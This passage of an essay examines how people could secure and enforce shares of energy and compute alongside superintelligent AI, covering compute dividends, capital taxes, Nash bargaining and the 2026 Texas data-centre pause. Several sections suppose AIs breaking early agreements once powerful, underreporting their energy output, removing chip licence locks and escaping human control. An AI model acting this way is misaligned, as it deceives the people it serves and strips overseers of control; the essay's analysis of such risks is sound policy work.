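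Under one indifferent superintelligence, a town's clinic has power until the superintelligence finds a better use for the electricity or the land. The town can still hold votes, but the superintelligence has no reason to look at the results. With several indifferent superintelligences, the town may last longer. It might lie between two of their territories, where neither wants to start a war over it, or it might have savings to buy power with and could ask a second AI for a better price. But the town could lose its power station on the first day of a war, even if nobody aimed at it, and none of the superintelligences would have a reason to repair it.

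Whether superintelligences care about people matters more than how many there are for energy and for rules, and probably for survival too. Replacing an indifferent superintelligence with a caring one would help people far more than adding more indifferent ones. The number matters most for whether people can leave, and for what happens if the builders give a system the wrong motives. Someone sure that a system would care about people would have little need for a second, but the less sure they are, the more reason they have to want several, provided the loyal systems could contain a disloyal one.

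If there were several superintelligences, some would probably care about people and others wouldn't. Caring need not be much of a disadvantage. Suppose both kinds start with half of all wealth and earn 10% a year, and the caring ones spend 1% of their income on people while the others reinvest everything. The caring systems' share of wealth would take about 2,200 years to fall to a tenth. If they spent half their income on people, it would take 44 years. People can live well on a very small part of the Sun's energy, so 1% is the more realistic figure, at least once machines have expanded beyond Earth.

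Caring about people becomes a serious disadvantage for a superintelligence when it rules out a winning strategy, such as striking first or industrialising Earth at full speed. If caring systems held most of the resources from the start, they might be able to stop others from using those strategies. If only one system in a hundred cared about people, it might have to choose between protecting them and ensuring its own survival.

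## How human shares could be decided and enforced

The main proposals for human shares of energy and compute would give people money, ownership or direct control of the resources. A person who gets only money depends on what others are willing to sell her, so two shares with the same price can give their holders very different amounts of influence.

### Compute, dividends, stock and reserves

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested "universal basic compute" on the *All-In* podcast in 2024. Everyone would get a slice of the compute behind a future GPT model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. This would give people flexible influence, but not much yet. The world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so an equal division would give each person one H100 for about three and a half minutes a day. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour,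 that is worth 18 cents.

People would also need a claim on future chips. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the usual AI chips, lose 30% of their value every year. At that rate, a chip received today would be worth about 3% of its current price in ten years. Anyone who uses a company's model must also accept the company's rules on what it may do, so a share of GPT's compute gives less control than the same amount of compute with a free choice of model.

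A government could instead own the compute and pay out the income as dividends. Trammell and Patel point out that this wouldn't require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could compete using the state's capital. People would receive cash and could vote, but they wouldn't make decisions about production. Alaska has paid its residents an equal dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans who objected could only elect somebody else, so protecting their dividend depended on their influence over the government.

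In 2025, Bostrom proposed "open global investment", in which companies would build advanced AI and investors anywhere could buy their shares. As Trammell and Patel describe it, the leading countries would merge their AI projects into a few very large public companies, or even just one, and regulate them like utilities. Shareholders would get dividends and votes in proportion to the shares they owned. The plan relies on existing stock exchanges and company law, but people need money to buy shares, and most have very little.

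Governments could hand out the shares for free. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Prices were rising fast and many people were poor, so they sold their vouchers quickly and cheaply, and a small number of buyers built up large holdings. Ownership of universal basic compute could become concentrated in the same way if people could sell their right to all future compute and not just this month's. A ban on selling the right would keep ownership spread out, but it would hurt someone who needed the money for an operation. Trammell and Patel consider a milder rule, which would limit how fast people may spend the assets that they and their heirs will have to live on.

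Governments could also reserve land or energy for human use, for example by keeping farmland for farms. This would protect people from machines that could outbid them and meet their energy needs whatever happened to wages. But if people may use the farmland only to grow food, they can't exchange it for influence over anything else.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital to counter the concentration of ownership, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would use the tax to give capital to people who have little, because redistributing only the income would leave decisions about production with the same few owners. They would tax large inheritances most heavily. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do.

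A tax on land alone would be easier to collect, since landlords can't move land abroad. But it can't take more than the land earns, or nobody would want to own it. Natural resources now earn about 5% of world income, which is too little to offset the concentration of everything else.

Capital can move to avoid taxes, and full automation would let it move faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and she makes all new investments in the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes her nearly a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100%, it takes less than a year. Governments have sometimes succeeded in pressuring tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking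 secrecy. But Switzerland was small enough to threaten, whereas a haven full of robot factories might outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that workers would end up paying a tax on income from capital. Suppose savers will invest only if they can keep 4% a year. If governments take half of the income, machines have to earn 8% before tax. Savers stop replacing old machines until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less, while savers still keep their 4%. If every country charged the same tax, savers couldn't escape it by moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

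This objection is strong as long as wages matter, which Albrecht thinks could be a long time. Chips become obsolete so quickly that capital might stop accumulating while workers still earned 20% or 30% of all income. If hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, each new machine has to earn at least 33%, however many machines already exist. The objection is weaker once wages have almost disappeared, because the tax can then take little from workers. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, and by more than a capital tax does today, but they would still impose it to limit inequality.

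AIs that owned capital might behave differently from Albrecht's savers. An AI whose only goal was to expand would reinvest everything at whatever return it could get, so a tax wouldn't lead it to spend more and save less. The AI would therefore bear the tax itself, if anyone could collect it.

| Proposal | What people get | Who decides how to use it | Can people sell it? | What happens as total resources grow |
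|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute | Computing time | Each person, within the developer's rules | Yes, at least the current slice | Depends on whether the slice is an amount or a percentage |
| Public ownership with dividends | Cash and a vote | The government | No | Dividends can grow, if politicians pay them |
| Global progressive capital tax | Capital, or income from it | Governments set the tax, and recipients control what they get | Yes, unless a law limits it | Payments grow with taxable capital |
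| Open global investment | Shares, with dividends and votes | Shareholders, under government regulation | Yes | Holdings grow with the companies |
| Reserved land or energy | The resource itself | Whoever governs the reserve | Usually not | The amount stays the same and the percentage shrinks |

### A fixed wattage or a fixed percentage

The last column of the table could matter most. The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. That averages 3.7 terawatts, or about 460 watts for each of eight billion people. Suppose governments reserve half of it for people, divided equally. They could write this into law as 230 watts per person or as 50% of all electricity, which would be the same amount on the first day.

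| | Fixed wattage per person | Fixed percentage of the total |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 230 watts each, 50% of supply | 230 watts each, 50% of supply |
| Supply grows a thousandfold | 230 watts each, 0.05% of supply | 230 kilowatts each, 50% of supply |
| Supply grows a thousandfold and population doubles | 230 watts each, 0.1% of supply | 115 kilowatts each, 50% of supply |
| Supply falls by half | 230 watts each, all of the supply | 115 watts each, 50% of supply |

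The fixed wattage is better insurance against a disaster, and more efficient chips and appliances would let people do more with 230 watts. But people with 0.05% of the electricity couldn't outbid or outvote anybody. The fixed percentage preserves their economic influence and makes each person's amount depend on the size of the population. If digital minds counted as people and could copy themselves, they could soon take most of either allotment.

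People couldn't use all of the larger amount on Earth. Half of the thousandfold supply would be about a hundred times the energy people use now, and using it all on Earth would warm the planet by roughly three degrees. They would have to use most of it elsewhere, perhaps by running computers in space, which somebody would have to operate for them.

A percentage is also harder to check than a fixed amount. A household can find out whether it is getting 230 watts by reading its own meter. To check its share of 50%, it needs to know the total, including the output of solar collectors that no human has visited. The owner of those collectors would gain by underreporting their output.

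A mixed rule might be easier to agree on: each person could get 230 watts, and people could equally share 1% of any supply above today's level. If supply grew a thousandfold, each person would have about 4.8 kilowatts, some 20 times the initial 230 watts. The AIs would have almost 99% of the total, so they would have much less to gain by breaking the rule than if people had half.

### What people could get by bargaining

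The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties would divide something if they could make a binding agreement. Each has a fallback, which is what it would get if they failed to agree. Under Nash's rule, they choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. In 1950 he proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the parties waste nothing, identical parties get identical treatment, the units in which each measures its satisfaction don't matter, and removing an option that nobody chose changes nothing.

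Suppose people get a share x of all resources and AIs get the rest. If both value resources in simple proportion to the amount, the rule is to maximise

(x − h) × (1 − x − a)

where h is the people's fallback and a is the AIs'. The answer is

x = (1 + h − a)/2

If people would get nothing without an agreement and the AIs would get 0.999 of the total, then people's share under an agreement, x, is 0.0005. The two sides negotiate only over the remaining 0.001 and split it equally.

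People might also value resources differently from AIs. A person needs the first kilowatt to stay alive but might use the thousandth to heat a swimming pool. If human utility is the square root of the share and both fallbacks are zero, the rule is to maximise √x × (1 − x), and people get one third instead of a half. People with these preferences would accept a guaranteed quarter of everything in place of a coin toss for all or nothing, and their bargaining position is weaker because they fear ending up with nothing more than AIs do.

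| People's fallback | AIs' fallback | Human utility | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | Equal to their share | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | Equal to their share | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | Square root of their share | 33% |
| 0 | 0.999 | Equal to their share | 0.05% |
| 0 | 0.999 | Square root of their share | 0.033% |

The fallbacks have a far larger effect than the preferences. By the formula, people gain half a percentage point for every point they add to their own fallback or take off the AIs' fallback. So they could strengthen their position by keeping farms and power stations that work without AI, or by making sure AIs still need something only people can provide.

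The value of a share also depends on the total being divided. If humanity held a 0.0005 share of the Sun's output, each person would get 24 terawatts, more than all of humanity uses today. The same share of today's energy supply would give each person 1.2 watts, too little to keep them fed. People who expected to be weak later would therefore want to agree on a percentage of everything the AIs might ever control, plus a minimum amount in the meantime.

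### Agreements made before power shifts

In the first row of the table, people can still switch the AIs off. People would then lose a tenth of the possible total and the AIs would lose everything, so the AIs would accept 5%, leaving people with 95%. Once the AIs are strong enough to get 99.9% of the total without a deal, a new negotiation would give people 0.05%. People would get nearly two thousand times as much by agreeing on shares early and making that agreement a condition of handing over any control.

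Human owners could have a similar reason to agree early. Suppose ten companies are racing to build a superintelligence, the winner will control everything, and each has a 10% chance of winning. If their owners' utility is the square root of what they get, a guaranteed tenth is worth 0.32 to each of them, and the gamble is worth only 0.1. All ten would therefore rather promise to share. After the race, the winner would no longer agree, because keeping everything would be worth 1 and sharing only 0.32. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies sign legally binding promises while the outcome is still uncertain. They would commit to give away much of any profit above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's output.

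Nash's rule assumes that the parties keep their agreement, but a party that has grown stronger may break it. In 1868, after an unsuccessful war against the Lakota leader Red Cloud, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Under the treaty, the Sioux would give up land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. Gold was found in the hills in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took them with signatures from about a tenth of the men. The Supreme Court ordered compensation in 1980, which came to more than $100 million with interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. They had obtained good terms by bargaining from strength, but only the United States' own courts could enforce them.

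An early agreement with AIs would need an enforcer strong enough to make breaking it unprofitable. If the AIs had promised people 95% of the total, they could raise their own share from 5% to 99.95% by breaking the agreement and negotiating again. To deter them, an enforcer would have to threaten an expected loss of more than 94.95% of the total. If they had promised people 1%, breaking the agreement would gain them only 0.95%, and an enforcer who caught them half the time would need to take just over 1.9% of the total as a penalty.

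People may do better to ask for less than their early strength would allow, because a modest but enforceable share is worth more than a large unenforceable one. Any agreement would also have to bind the AIs' successors, since the system that signs it may not be in charge fifty years later.

### Data centres and the Texas grid

People already argue over how much electricity data centres should get. These disputes show what it takes to control access to a scarce resource, but they are only a limited guide to bargaining with a superintelligence because they are between human users and human owners.

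Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that they would use 950 in 2030, or about 3% of demand. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the figure to 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. These shares are small, but data centres cluster in a few places. They can raise prices for everybody where electricity is already scarce, by requiring new power stations and lines, or lower prices where there is plenty to spare, by spreading the cost of existing equipment over more sales. The IEA notes that policymakers ultimately decide who pays.

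By August 2026, large users in Texas had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The data centres' requests alone came to nearly eight times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025, so many were surely speculative. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop connecting data centres until they had finished auditing each project's electricity, water, finances and owners. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, postponed a study to determine how much power each large project could have.

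Abbott added a second pause on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. That pause ended in mid-November, and one of the first permits afterwards went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Fox 7 Austin also reported that the audit was complete, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that ERCOT had only finished gathering information on community impacts. By 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December, a week before the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss its findings.

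Texas also began to sort the queue. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier of its study and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts. In November the utility commission's staff proposed a standard contract under which large users would pay the full cost of their connection, report their energy and water use, and in some circumstances let ERCOT give their capacity to others. The state can insist on such terms because it negotiates before the data centre is connected to the grid, and imposing them would be harder once the company was a major local employer.

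The audit shows how hard it is even to learn who uses what. It had more than 250 questions, and 95% of projects had responded by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). But ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential. When it asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish, the developers of only six were open to it. Residents who wanted to know whether they were getting a fair share of the grid would have to trust a summary of the answers.

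Some developers can also avoid those who control access to the grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the August order may not cover sites that generate all their own power, or those in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of their own gas-fired power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

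Voters could still change the policy. In November they replaced Abbott with Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres and takes office in January. The election was about many things besides data centres, but nobody doubts that a new governor can give the agencies new orders and that the companies will have to respond, because the police, judges and grid operators are all still human.

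### Who could enforce a share

Texas can make companies wait because it controls a grid they need. People could similarly control a superintelligence's access to energy and compute while it depended on their power lines and chip factories. They might build chips that stop working unless a public body renews their licence every month. This control would last only until the superintelligence could remove the lock or make its own chips, much as a data centre with its own gas turbines no longer needs the state's grid.

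People would be somewhat safer if they held their share physically. A town with solar panels on its roofs keeps its electricity unless somebody takes it, while a town that owns 1% of a distant power station loses its electricity as soon as the operator stops sending it. A superintelligence would have to attack the first town to cut off its electricity, and other powers would notice, but it could cut off the second just by stopping delivery. However, people can't guard much this way, and a superintelligence willing to attack could take the panels too.

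Other superintelligences could enforce a much larger share if they could detect breaches and had a reason to punish them. They would find it easier to notice something blocking Earth's sunlight than to audit half of the solar system's energy. As with property law, they would be more likely to act if the agreement that protected people's share also protected their own.

If a single superintelligence needed nothing from people, nobody could force it to give them a share of compute and energy. People would depend on its willingness to defer to them or keep its promises. Courts and inspectors would therefore have to act before the system had any power to refuse. They could require the company building it to train it to have the goal of giving people their share, and to let outsiders test whether the training had worked. They could also withhold electricity until it had.
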